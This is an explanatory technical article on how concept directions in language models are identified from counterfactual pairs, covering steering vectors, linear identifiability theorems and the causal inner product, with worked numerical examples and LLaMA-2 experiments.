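# Identifying concept directions in language models from counterfactual pairs

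## Concepts, counterfactual pairs and identifiability

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that corresponds to one property of text, such as the language of a sentence or the gender of the person it describes. Researchers look for these vectors to learn what a model represents and to change what it writes. Many start from counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of texts or words that differ only in the value of one concept, such as "My brother can't come" and "My sister can't come", or "king" and "queen". Subtracting the model's internal state on one member from its state on the other gives a difference vector. Researchers usually average many difference vectors and add the result to the model's internal state while it generates text. A concept direction is identifiable if the data single out one direction for the concept rather than leaving many equally good candidates.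 Statisticians have studied identifiability in other models for decades.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept as any factor of variation that one can change in isolation. They formalize it as a latent (unobserved) variable that depends on the context and influences the next word. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. English/French and male/female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English/French and English/Russian are not, because an English word cannot be changed into French and Russian at the same time.

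### From a context to the next token

A language model receives a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, write such a model as two functions. The function f turns the context x into a vector f(x) of d numbers, the embedding. The function g gives each token y a vector g(y) of the same length, the unembedding, which the model stores in its output layer. (Elsewhere "embedding" often means the vector for a token at the input; here it always means the final vector for the whole context.) The score of a token is the inner product f(x)·g(y), and the softmax formula turns scores into probabilities:

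p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Training adjusts f and g to make the tokens that actually follow in the training text as probable as possible.

Suppose d = 2, the embedding is (2, 1), and the vocabulary has two tokens, "he" with unembedding (1, 0) and "she" with unembedding (0, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The logarithm of their ratio is 1, which is the inner product of the embedding with (1, −1), the difference between the two unembeddings. Probabilities therefore depend on differences between unembeddings, and adding the same vector to every unembedding leaves the probabilities unchanged. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that GPT-2, GPT-3 and several other kinds of model fit the same formula.

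The embedding is the last of a long series of vectors. In a transformer, the usual architecture, every layer adds its output to a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes. The value of that vector at a given layer is an activation. Only the final activation is combined directly with the unembeddings. An activation in the middle of the stack affects the output through all the remaining layers, which are nonlinear. Much of the theory is about the final activation, but people who steer models mostly intervene in the middle layers.

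### Steering vectors as averages

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* used a single pair of prompts, for instance one about love and one about hate, and added the difference of their activations to the model's activations on other prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with a dataset. Each of their pairs consists of one multiple-choice question followed by two different answer letters, one for the behaviour of interest and one for its opposite. They recorded the activation h at the answer letter, subtracted, and averaged over the n pairs:

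v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)].

During generation, they added αv to the activation at every position after the user's prompt, with a positive or negative multiplier α. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction by humans was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. Steering worked less well for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering and fell slightly whether α was positive or negative.

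The argument for using pairs, which Panickssery and colleagues offer as an intuition, is that everything the two prompts share cancels in the subtraction. This holds only to the extent that the pairs differ in just one concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that contrasting prompts often also differ in length, syntax, answer format and task framing, so the average may contain those differences too.

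### Two concepts in two dimensions

What such an average recovers depends on how concepts enter the activations. A common assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) write as z = Ac in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. Here z is the model's vector for the text, c lists the values of the concepts, and A is an unknown matrix with one column per concept. If two texts differ by δ in their concepts, their vectors differ by Aδ.

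Suppose there are two concepts, gender (c₁) and formality (c₂), and that A has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then

z = c₁(1, 0) + c₂(1, 1) = (c₁ + c₂, c₂).

A text with c = (0, 2) has the vector (2, 2). Its counterpart with c = (1, 2) has the vector (3, 2), and the difference is (1, 0), the first column of A. The difference is the same at every level of formality. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises gender by one unit and leaves formality unchanged, so (1, 0) is the steering direction for gender.

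Measuring gender requires a different vector from steering it. The first coordinate of z is c₁ + c₂, so the inner product of z with (1, 0) changes with both gender and formality. The second coordinate is formality alone, so subtracting it from the first leaves gender: (1, −1)·z = c₁. The reading direction for gender is therefore (1, −1), the first row of the inverse of A. It lies 45 degrees from the steering direction and works poorly for steering, because adding it to z raises gender by two units and lowers formality by one.

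Neuroscientists met the same problem in brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) consider one channel that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and a second that records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, which gives weights of (1, −1). Anyone who took a large weight as a sign of the signal would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains it. In another example, two classes have different means in channel 1 and equal means in channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The optimal linear classifier puts twice as much weight on channel 2 as on channel 1. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone, so these weights predict the class better even though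 they are misleading about which channel differs between classes. A linear probe, a classifier trained on a language model's activations to detect a concept, can be misread in the same way.

A concept's reading and steering directions generally differ because of how an inverse is defined. Multiplying the inverse of A by A gives the identity matrix, so the reading direction for gender has inner product 1 with the gender column and 0 with every other column. It is therefore orthogonal to every other concept's steering direction. The steering direction for gender need not be, and the two can be parallel only if the gender column is orthogonal to the other columns. In two dimensions, the angle between the reading and steering directions is 10 degrees when the columns are 80 degrees apart, and 45 degrees when the columns are 45 degrees apart. Next-token training gives no reason to expect orthogonal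 columns, since applying an invertible linear map to the embeddings and a compensating one to the unembeddings leaves every probability unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore use separate vectors for measuring a concept and intervening on it, and then define an inner product under which the two coincide.

### Identifiability and its two grades

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the standard definition, under which a statistical model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Its counterexample is a simulated coin, where a computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation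 of 2 gives heads with probability 0.69, and so does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6. Because the model gives both settings the same distribution of tosses, neither more tosses nor a better estimation method can distinguish them.

Theorems usually can't establish exact uniqueness, so they establish uniqueness up to a stated set of changes. Under linear identifiability, an estimate of the concepts in the running example would equal Lc for some unknown invertible matrix L. Its two coordinates might be c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂, which retain all the information in c but each mix the two concepts. Raising the first coordinate by one unit while holding the second fixed raises gender and formality by half a unit each.

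Identifiability up to permutation and scaling is much stricter than linear identifiability. It allows an estimate such as (−2c₂, c₁/2), because each coordinate depends on one concept and only the order, sign and units are arbitrary. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives a nonlinear version, in which each learned coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one true variable. Finding a steering vector that changes only one concept requires the stricter form, at least for that concept. Linear identifiability is enough for training a probe on labelled data, because the probe can undo a linear mixture.

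### Latent factors and paired data

Causal representation learning tries to recover latent causal variables, and sometimes the graph of influences among them, from complex observations such as images or text. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, call identifiability the field's central theme. This is because Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if independent sources pass through an unrestricted nonlinear mixing function, infinitely many different sets of sources explain the mixture. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, showed that any two or more independent factors with a density can be transformed in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the distribution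 of the data unchanged. The simplest case is a rotation. If gender and formality were independent normal variables with equal variance, then their sum and difference, suitably scaled, would be too, and a method given only single texts could not tell which pair of variables had produced them. The theorem does not rule out methods that build in the right assumptions about the data, but such assumptions were hard to find in practice. Across more than 12,000 image models, the random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method.

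Counterfactual pairs can distinguish the true description from the rotated one. When two texts differ only in gender, one coordinate changes in the true description but both change in the rotated one, so requiring some coordinates to stay fixed within each pair rules out the rotation. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They assumed independent continuous factors, a smooth invertible map from factors to observations, and pairs that differ in a known number of factors, without labels for which ones. The set of shared factors must also vary enough across pairs that, for each factor, two of these sets can have only that factor in common. Under these conditions, pairs identify every factor up to order and an invertible change of its scale. Independence is a strong assumption for text, where formality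 and subject matter, for example, tend to be correlated.

### Training, pairs and behaviour

Three questions about uniqueness are easily confused. One is whether training determines a model's representation uniquely. Two models can assign the same probability to every next token and still have different internal representations. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, where every successful training run arrives at the same representation up to a simple transformation, from structural identifiability, where that representation also matches the factors that generated the data. A representation can be statistically identifiable without being structurally identifiable. For example, every run could produce the same mixture of gender and formality.

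Whether pairs determine a direction within a given representation is a separate question. Here the model is already trained, so A is fixed, and the researcher can record activations. In the running example, the researcher can recover the column (1, 0) from a single clean gender pair, even if another training run would have produced a different A.

Steering behaviour alone identifies a concept direction less precisely than clean counterfactual pairs do. Suppose a third coordinate has no effect on later layers. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) would then steer the model identically, although a clean pair would yield only the first. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) generalise this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. A small steering vector v changes the output scores by roughly Jv, where the matrix J holds the sensitivities of the scores to the activation,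 so adding to v any vector that J sends to zero leaves Jv unchanged. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, they added random unit vectors at right angles to v and measured five traits in the output. The average shift was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

That evidence is weaker than the argument it accompanies, because the shift would also be small if the added vector were short relative to v, or if neither version changed the trait much. The argument also has a gap, since J varies from prompt to prompt and a truly invisible vector must be mapped to zero by every J. Such vectors may well exist in the middle layers. They cannot exist at the embedding if the differences between unembeddings span the whole space, because every nonzero vector then changes the score gap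 between at least one pair of tokens.

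## What next-token training fixes about a model's representation

Roeder and colleagues proved that, under a condition on the vocabulary and the contexts, the representations of two models with identical next-token probabilities differ only by a linear map. Marconato and colleagues worked out what remains true without that condition.

### Changes that leave every probability the same

Take any invertible matrix B and any vector b, and replace the vectors of a model as follows:

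g′(y) = Bg(y) + b and f′(x) = (B⁻¹)ᵀf(x), where ᵀ marks the transpose.

The new score of token y in context x is

f′(x)·g′(y) = f(x)·B⁻¹(Bg(y) + b) = f(x)·g(y) + f(x)·B⁻¹b.

The last term depends on the context but not on the token, so it adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it. The next-token probabilities and the training loss therefore stay the same.

Combining the two examples from the previous section shows what such a change does. A text with gender 1 and formality 1 has the embedding (2, 1). The difference between the unembeddings of "he" and "she" is (1, −1), the reading direction for gender, so the log odds of "he" against "she" equal the gender value c₁. A third token, "sir", has the unembedding (1, 1). Its difference from "he" is (0, 1), so the log odds of "sir" against "he" equal the formality value c₂. For this text, the scores of "he", "she" and "sir"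 are 2, 1 and 3, which give probabilities of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.

This model is Model 1 in the table below. Model 2 results from the matrix B with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Model 3 results from dividing the first coordinate of every unembedding by 10 and multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by 10.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the text | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (20, 1) |
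| Unembedding of "he" | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0) |
| Unembedding of "she" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Unembedding of "sir" | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (0.1, 1) |
| Scores | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Steering direction for gender | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Steering direction for formality | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Cosine of the two steering directions | 0.71 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Reading direction for gender | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.1, −1) |
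| Angle between reading and steering gender | 45° | 0° | 84° |

The scores also agree for every other text. Adding b = (1, 0) to every unembedding in Model 2 would change the scores for this text to 3, 2 and 4 but would not change the probabilities.

Gender and formality are orthogonal in Model 2 and almost parallel in Model 3, but we couldn't determine which model is right from any amount of text. An invertible matrix can map any two independent vectors to any other two independent vectors, so the cosine between two independent directions can take any value strictly between −1 and 1 without affecting the loss. Their lengths are also arbitrary. However, the inner product of an embedding difference with an unembedding difference stays constant. In all three models, the steering direction for gender has inner product 1 with the reading direction for gender, because one more unit of gender always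 raises the log odds of "he" against "she" by 1.

### The linear identifiability theorem

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues rules out any further freedom if a diversity condition holds. In Marconato and colleagues' version, the embeddings must span the whole d-dimensional space, and so must the differences between unembeddings, which requires at least d + 1 tokens. A two-dimensional model whose only tokens are "he" and "she" fails the condition because its single difference vector, (1, −1), cannot span a plane. With "sir" as a third token, the differences span the plane.

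Suppose that two models with embeddings of the same length d assign the same probability to every token in every context, and that the diversity condition holds. Then there is a single invertible matrix L such that

f′(x) = Lf(x) for every context x,

and each difference between two unembeddings in the second model is (L⁻¹)ᵀ times the corresponding difference in the first. These are exactly the changes described above, with L = (B⁻¹)ᵀ.

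The proof starts from the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. Both models have the same ratio for tokens y₁ and y₂, and the normalizing sum cancels within each ratio. Taking logarithms gives

f′(x)·[g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)] = f(x)·[g(y₁) − g(y₂)].

This is one linear equation about f′(x). Now choose d pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are independent, and write these vectors as the columns of a matrix D for the first model and D′ for the second. The d equations together read

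D′ᵀf′(x) = Dᵀf(x), and hence f′(x) = (D′ᵀ)⁻¹Dᵀf(x).

L, the matrix in front of f(x), is computed only from unembeddings, so it is the same for every context. For Models 1 and 2, the pairs "he"/"she" and "sir"/"he" are enough to compute L. Their unembedding differences are (1, −1) and (0, 1) in Model 1, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in Model 2. D′ is then the identity matrix, and L has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). L maps Model 1's embedding (2, 1) to Model 2's embedding (1, 1), as in the table.

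The result for unembeddings follows by substitution. Let δ and δ′ be the differences between the unembeddings of the same two tokens in the first and second models. Replacing f′(x) with Lf(x) in the log-ratio equation gives f(x)·(Lᵀδ′ − δ) = 0 for every context. Since the embeddings f(x) span the whole space, the vector in brackets must be zero, so δ′ = (L⁻¹)ᵀδ.

Roeder and colleagues state this part for the unembeddings themselves, as g′(y) = Bg(y). This is slightly too strong, because in general a matrix can't reproduce the shift by a constant b. Marconato and colleagues avoid the problem by stating the result only for differences between unembeddings, and they need the diversity condition for only one of the two models.

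Roeder and colleagues think language models can easily meet the condition because their vocabularies are large. They add that randomly initialized unembeddings have linearly dependent differences with probability zero. This argument is strongest at the start of training, and it rules out only exact dependence. If the difference between "sir" and "he" were (0, 0.01) instead of (0, 1), the condition would still hold, but an error of 0.05 in the log odds would shift the inferred formality by 5 units. Roeder and colleagues suggest choosing other token pairs in such cases, but this helps only if better pairs exist.

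They also tested whether the representations of separately trained models are close to linearly related. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two models' coordinates that correlate best. The average correlation is 1 if each representation is an invertible linear function of the other. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, the labels came from a network with the same architecture as the trained models, so an exact fit was possible. The representations of two networks trained from different random starting points agreed up to a linear map after about 4,000 training steps. In a second experiment, models learned to match the top and bottom halves of small photographs, and the agreement increased with the amount of data and the width of the networks.

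Roeder and colleagues compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, keeping between 16 and 768 leading principal components of each layer. The final embeddings were much more strongly correlated across models than the activations at three earlier layers. This agrees with the theory, which places no constraint on earlier layers. However, the four models differ in width and prediction quality, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

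### Models of different widths and unused directions

Marconato and colleagues removed the requirement of equal width along with the diversity condition. Let F be the space that a model's embeddings span, and G the space that its unembedding differences span. Any part of an embedding that is orthogonal to G has no effect on the probabilities, and neither does any part of an unembedding difference that is orthogonal to F. Two subspaces therefore contain everything that matters for prediction:

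- M is the orthogonal projection of G onto F, and it holds the part of the embeddings that counts.
- N is the orthogonal projection of F onto G, and it holds the part of the unembedding differences that counts.

P_M and P_N are the projections onto these subspaces, and g₀(y) is the unembedding of y minus that of a fixed reference token. Then f(x)·g₀(y) = P_M f(x)·P_N g₀(y) for every context and token. M and N always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity of the model. It can be much smaller than d. For example, if the embeddings span the first two axes of a three-dimensional space and the unembedding differences span the first and third, then M and N are both the first axis and the effective complexity is 1. M and N can also differ. If F is the line through (1, 0) and G is the line through (1, 1), then M is F and N is G.

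Theorem 5 of the paper states that two models have the same next-token distribution if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. This means that their effective complexities are equal and that invertible linear maps Q and R connect the parts that count:

P_M f(x) = Q P_M′ f′(x) and P_N g₀(y) = R P_N′ g₀′(y).

Q and R must also be compatible, so that all inner products agree. The proof again begins with log-probability ratios, but uses pseudo-inverses where D and D′ have no ordinary inverse. If the two models have the same width and the diversity condition holds, M and N are the whole space and the theorem reduces to the linear one. Because the condition holds in both directions, all models that produce the same distribution have the same effective complexity, whatever their width.

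We can see what the theorem leaves open by adding a third coordinate to Model 1. In the resulting Model 4, the embedding is (c₁ + c₂, c₂, h(x)), where h(x) is the number of words in the text, and the third coordinate of every unembedding is zero. M and N are both the plane of the first two coordinates, and the effective complexity is still 2. Model 4 makes the same predictions as Model 1, and would still do so if h(x) were the square of the word count or a random number for each text.

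Marconato and colleagues construct a similar case in two dimensions, with three tokens whose unembeddings are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). All differences between them lie along the second axis. Adding a high-frequency cosine wave to the first coordinate of the embeddings changes no probability, but the old and new embeddings are not linear functions of each other. The loss does not constrain the components outside M, so such distortions can have any size or shape.

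### Which linear properties all equivalent models share

Researchers often find that differences such as "easy" minus "easiest" and "lucky" minus "luckiest" are parallel. Marconato and colleagues asked whether such a pattern in one model must also appear in every model with the same distribution.

Their Lemma 8 translates parallelism into probabilities. Two unembedding differences are parallel within N if and only if there is a nonzero number β such that, in every context s,

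log [p(y₀ | s) / p(y₁ | s)] = β log [p(y₂ | s) / p(y₃ | s)].

For "he"/"she" and "his"/"her", this requirement would mean that the two log odds rise and fall together in all contexts. But "her" can also be an object, as in "I saw her", where "his" doesn't fit. The odds of "his" against "her" therefore depend on grammar as well as gender, so a model that predicts English well cannot make the two differences exactly parallel. The lemma also doesn't depend on meaning, so any four strings can satisfy it if their probabilities have the right symmetry.

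The right-hand condition involves only probabilities, so it is the same for all equivalent models. This gives Theorem 15, which states that two unembedding differences are parallel within N in one model if and only if the corresponding differences are parallel within N′ in the other. The same reasoning, with Q in place of R, shows that differences between the embeddings of two contexts are parallel within M in all equivalent models or in none.

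There is no such guarantee outside M and N. Suppose that in Model 4 the two texts in one gender pair are equally long, while those in another differ in length by five words. The difference vectors are then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5), the two vectors from the previous section that steer identically. Their parts in M are the same, but their cosine similarity is 0.20.

Researchers nevertheless see parallel differences in plots of whole vectors. Many of these plots use principal component analysis, which shows the directions of greatest variance. Large distortions outside M and N would dominate such plots and hide the parallelism, so Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions are small in the models people have examined. They suggest this could be because the chosen width happens to satisfy the diversity condition, or because the architecture and training algorithm favour some equivalent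 models over others. Their theorems do not show which explanation is correct.

Theorem 14 concerns a different property, which the paper calls relational linearity. Take a text s and append a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?". Let Γ be a space of unembedding differences relevant to the reply, for instance the line through the difference between "yes" and "no". The model represents q linearly on Γ if there are a matrix A_q and a vector a_q such that, for every text s,

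P_Γ f(s followed by q) = P_Γ (A_q f(s) + a_q).

The log odds of "yes" against "no" after the question are then a linear function, plus a constant, of the embedding before the question, so a linear probe on f(s) can reproduce the model's answer. The theorem guarantees that relational linearity carries over to every equivalent model if Γ lies in N and the directions of f(s) that A_q uses to compute the reply lie in M.

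In the running example, suppose the log odds of "yes" after "Is this person a man?" are 4c₁ − 2. A probe on Model 1 needs the weights (4, −4), and a probe on Model 2 needs (4, 0). Both probes are exact, because gender affects the choice between "he" and "she" and so lies in M.

Text length in Model 4 fails the second condition. Suppose the log odds of "yes" after "Is this text long?" rise linearly with the word count h(x). A linear probe on the third coordinate then predicts these log odds perfectly. An equivalent model could store the square of the word count there and give identical answers, but no linear probe on that coordinate would match them. This can matter in practice because a transformer answers a later question using activations in earlier layers, not the final embedding of the original text. The loss does not require that embedding to linearly represent a concept that has no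 influence on the very next token.

### Comparing concept directions

Comparing the raw vectors of two models can be misleading, even if the models have the same width and identical predictions. The steering direction for formality is (1, 1) in Model 1 and (0, 1) in Model 2, which gives a cosine of 0.71 although the two vectors have the same effect. The steering directions for gender in Model 1 and formality in Model 3 have a cosine of 0.995, although they belong to different concepts.

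One sound way to compare directions between two models is to estimate L first, for instance by regressing the second model's embeddings on the first's over a large set of shared texts. A steering direction v in the first model then corresponds to Lv in the second, and a reading direction w corresponds to (L⁻¹)ᵀw. Another way is to compare the directions' effects on log odds, which doesn't require L. For example, adding any of the three formality vectors in the table leaves the log odds of "he" against "she" unchanged and raises those of "sir" against "he" by 1. If the diversity condition fails, only the parts of steering directions within M are comparable.

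The mean of the vectors Lδ is L times the mean of the vectors δ, so L maps the mean difference vector in one model to the mean difference vector in the other. This need not hold if the researcher first scales each difference to length 1, or uses the first principal component instead of the mean, because both steps depend on lengths.

Cosine similarity is well defined within a single model, but the next-token distribution does not determine most of its values. Under the diversity condition, all equivalent models agree on whether two directions are exactly parallel and whether one direction is a weighted sum of others. They can disagree on whether two directions are orthogonal, or even nearly parallel. A cosine of zero between two concept vectors is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model treats the concepts as unrelated, though it may reveal something about the architecture or the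 training algorithm. Park and colleagues' inner product is one response to this ambiguity.

### Assumptions behind the theorems

All these results compare models whose next-token probabilities are exactly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (2025) and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) take up the case in which they are only close. To get from equal probabilities to separately trained models, Marconato and colleagues make further assumptions:

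- Each model can represent the true distribution of text exactly. A fixed width d may rule this out.
- Training reaches a global optimum of the loss, and does not stop early or settle in a local one.
- The models share one vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for the tokens that two different vocabularies have in common.
- The functions f and g can take any form, so that only the width limits what a model can express.

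The first assumption conflicts with the softmax formula, which gives every token a probability above zero. Marconato and colleagues point out that many sequences never occur in real text. To give such a sequence probability zero, a model would need an infinite gap between two scores, so no finite set of vectors fits the true distribution exactly.

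## Concept directions from pairs of words

Next-token training does not determine the angle between two concept directions, so comparing directions requires a further assumption. Park and colleagues assume that directions should be orthogonal if their concepts can vary independently. This assumption lets them derive a direction for reading a concept and a direction for steering it, using only pairs of words such as "king" and "queen".

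Park and colleagues consider only binary concepts and give each one an order, such as male→female, so that the sign of a direction is meaningful. Changing a concept W and nothing else turns one output word, y₀, into another, y₁. They also assume that the output word alone determines the value of the concept ("king" always implies male, for example), so a list of word pairs is enough to specify the concept.

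### Reading directions

A concept has a reading direction r_W (Park and colleagues call it the unembedding representation) if the unembedding difference of every counterfactual pair is a positive multiple of it:

g(y₁) − g(y₀) = a r_W, with a > 0.

The number a can differ between pairs. "Queen" minus "king" must be parallel to "woman" minus "man", but it can be longer or shorter.

Theorem 2.2 of the paper links this definition to measurement. The softmax formula gives the log odds of the two words, and the definition replaces their difference with r_W:

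log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·[g(y₁) − g(y₀)] = a f(x)·r_W.

If the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log odds between them are a linear function of the embedding, and the same direction, r_W, works for every other pair. A trained probe can differ from r_W. If French text were mostly about men, for example, a gender probe could learn to rely on signs of French. The vector r_W would not contain this correlation, because both words in each pair, such as "king"/"queen" or "roi"/"reine", are in the same language.

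### Steering directions

The steering direction comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England, " and "She is the monarch of England, ". The second context should make female words more probable, but it should not change the probabilities for any causally separable concept Z among words of a given gender. If the embedding differences of all such pairs are positive multiples of one vector v_W, this vector is the steering direction, which the paper calls the embedding representation.

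Lemma 2.4 connects the two kinds of direction:

v_W·r_W > 0, and v_W·r_Z = 0 for every Z that is causally separable from W.

To see why, let Z be English→French. The log odds of "roi" against "king" are a f(x)·r_Z, so they are the same in two contexts exactly when the difference between the embeddings is orthogonal to r_Z. It follows directly that adding t v_W to an embedding changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by a t v_W·r_W, which grows with t, and leaves the log odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged (Theorem 2.5).

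A converse of the lemma identifies the steering direction if d − 1 concepts are separable from W and their reading directions, together with r_W, form a basis of the space. Only one line is orthogonal to those d − 1 reading directions, and the condition v_W·r_W > 0 fixes the sign. With fewer concepts, many vectors satisfy the lemma. The paper's experiments use LLaMA-2 7B, which has d = 4,096, and 27 concepts, which give at most 26 orthogonality constraints on each steering direction. The vectors that meet these constraints form a space of at least 4,070 dimensions.

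### The causal inner product

Finding thousands of further concepts is impractical, so Park and colleagues use the spread of the whole vocabulary instead. They consider inner products of the form uᵀKu′, where K is a symmetric positive definite matrix, and call such an inner product causal if r_WᵀKr_Z = 0 for every pair of separable concepts. If the inner product is causal, the vector Kr_W satisfies both conditions of the lemma. If the basis condition also holds, Kr_W is the steering direction, up to its length (Theorem 3.2).

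Two assumptions make it possible to calculate K:

- There are d mutually separable concepts whose reading directions form a basis.
- For words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, v_W·g(y) and v_Z·g(y) are uncorrelated if W and Z are separable. Learning that a random word is French, for example, should reveal little about its gender.

Let the columns of a matrix U be the d reading directions, each scaled to length 1 under K. Orthogonality gives UᵀKU = I, so K⁻¹ = UUᵀ. The steering directions are the columns of KU. Because they are uncorrelated over the vocabulary,

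UᵀK Cov(g) KU = D⁻¹,

where Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings and D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Since UᵀK = U⁻¹, this becomes Cov(g) = UD⁻¹Uᵀ.

The assumptions do not determine D. A symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries and orthogonality imposes d(d − 1)/2 constraints, so d numbers remain free. Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing them and set D = I, which gives

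K = Cov(g)⁻¹ and v_W = Cov(g)⁻¹r_W.

Choosing D sets a unit of length for each of the d concepts. The choice doesn't affect their steering directions, but it changes the angles between vectors that combine several concepts.

Whitening is an equivalent procedure that multiplies the centred unembeddings by Cov(g)^(−1/2). The whitened vectors then have the same variance in every direction, and their ordinary inner product equals the causal one. The result is the same for all the equivalent models of the previous section, because replacing g with Bg + b also replaces Cov(g) with B Cov(g) Bᵀ, and the two changes cancel.

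We can apply the formula to Model 1 from the previous section after adding a fourth word, "madam", with the unembedding (0, 2), so that the vocabulary contains every combination of gender and formality. The covariance matrix has rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.5), and its inverse has rows (8, 4) and (4, 4). The inverse maps the reading direction for gender, (1, −1), to (4, 0), and the reading direction for formality, (0, 1), to (4, 4). These are multiples of the correct steering directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), although the calculation uses no contexts. In Model 3, the same calculation gives (40, 0) and (40, 4), which also match the table.

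If we remove "madam" again, the only formal word is male, so gender and formality are correlated over the vocabulary. The inverse covariance has the rows (6, 3) and (3, 6), and it maps (1, −1) to (3, −3). Adding this vector raises the log odds of "he" against "she" by 6, but it also lowers those of "sir" against "he" by 3. A single missing word thus makes the steering direction change formality as well as gender, even though the reading direction is exact.

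The basis assumption also has a limit, because LLaMA-2 7B's 4,096-dimensional representation space has room for at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal vectors. If the languages in the training data contain more mutually separable concepts than that, all with reading directions, no exact causal inner product exists for the model.

### Experiments on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts. They list 22 of these, including verb→past tense, male→female and country→capital, as coming from the Big Analogy Test Set (BATS), a collection of word pairs for analogy tests. Four others are language pairs, such as English→French, and one is word frequency, with pairs such as "bad" and "terrible". According to an appendix, ChatGPT-4 generated the word pairs for eight of the 27 concepts, including three of those listed as coming from BATS. The number of pairs per concept ranges from 4 for pronoun→possessive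 to 63 for singular→plural, with 11 for male→female.

Every word had to be a single token. This excludes "princess", which the model splits into "prin" and "cess". It creates noise too, because the French words "bas" and "est" are also tokens in English words such as "basil" and "estuary".

The researchers first tested whether the pairs for one concept point in a common direction. For each pair, they estimated r_W as the mean difference over the other pairs and projected the pair's own difference onto it, using the causal inner product. Including the pair itself in the mean would make the test too easy, since even 13 mutually orthogonal vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.28 with their mean. For comparison, they also projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. The counterfactual pairs aligned with the concept direction much better than random pairs for every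 concept except thing→part, which includes pairs such as "bus" and "seats". This may be because the thing→part pairs don't share a single concept, as a bus and its seats have a different relation from an animal and its tail.

The second test used 218 contexts from French Wikipedia and 214 from Spanish Wikipedia. The inner product of the embedding with the French→Spanish direction separated the two languages, while the inner product with the male→female direction did not. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the inner product with the mean difference equals the average log odds of the Spanish words against their French translations. Any model that gives higher probability to French words in French text and to Spanish words in Spanish text would therefore pass.

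The third test intervened on the embedding. ChatGPT-4 wrote contexts that should end in "king", and the researchers kept 15 for which "king" was the model's most probable next word. They then added αv_W to the embedding of each context. The male→female vector raised the log odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly changed those of "King" against "king". The lower→upper vector, for capitalization, raised the second but hardly changed the first, and the French→Spanish vector had little effect on either. The table shows how the most probable next words after "Long live the" change as α increases for the male→female vector. Each number is a word's rank, and a dash means the word was not among the top five.

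| Next word | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| King | 2 | 4 | – | – | – |
| queen | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Queen | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| lady | – | – | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| woman | – | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| women | – | – | – | 5 | 5 |
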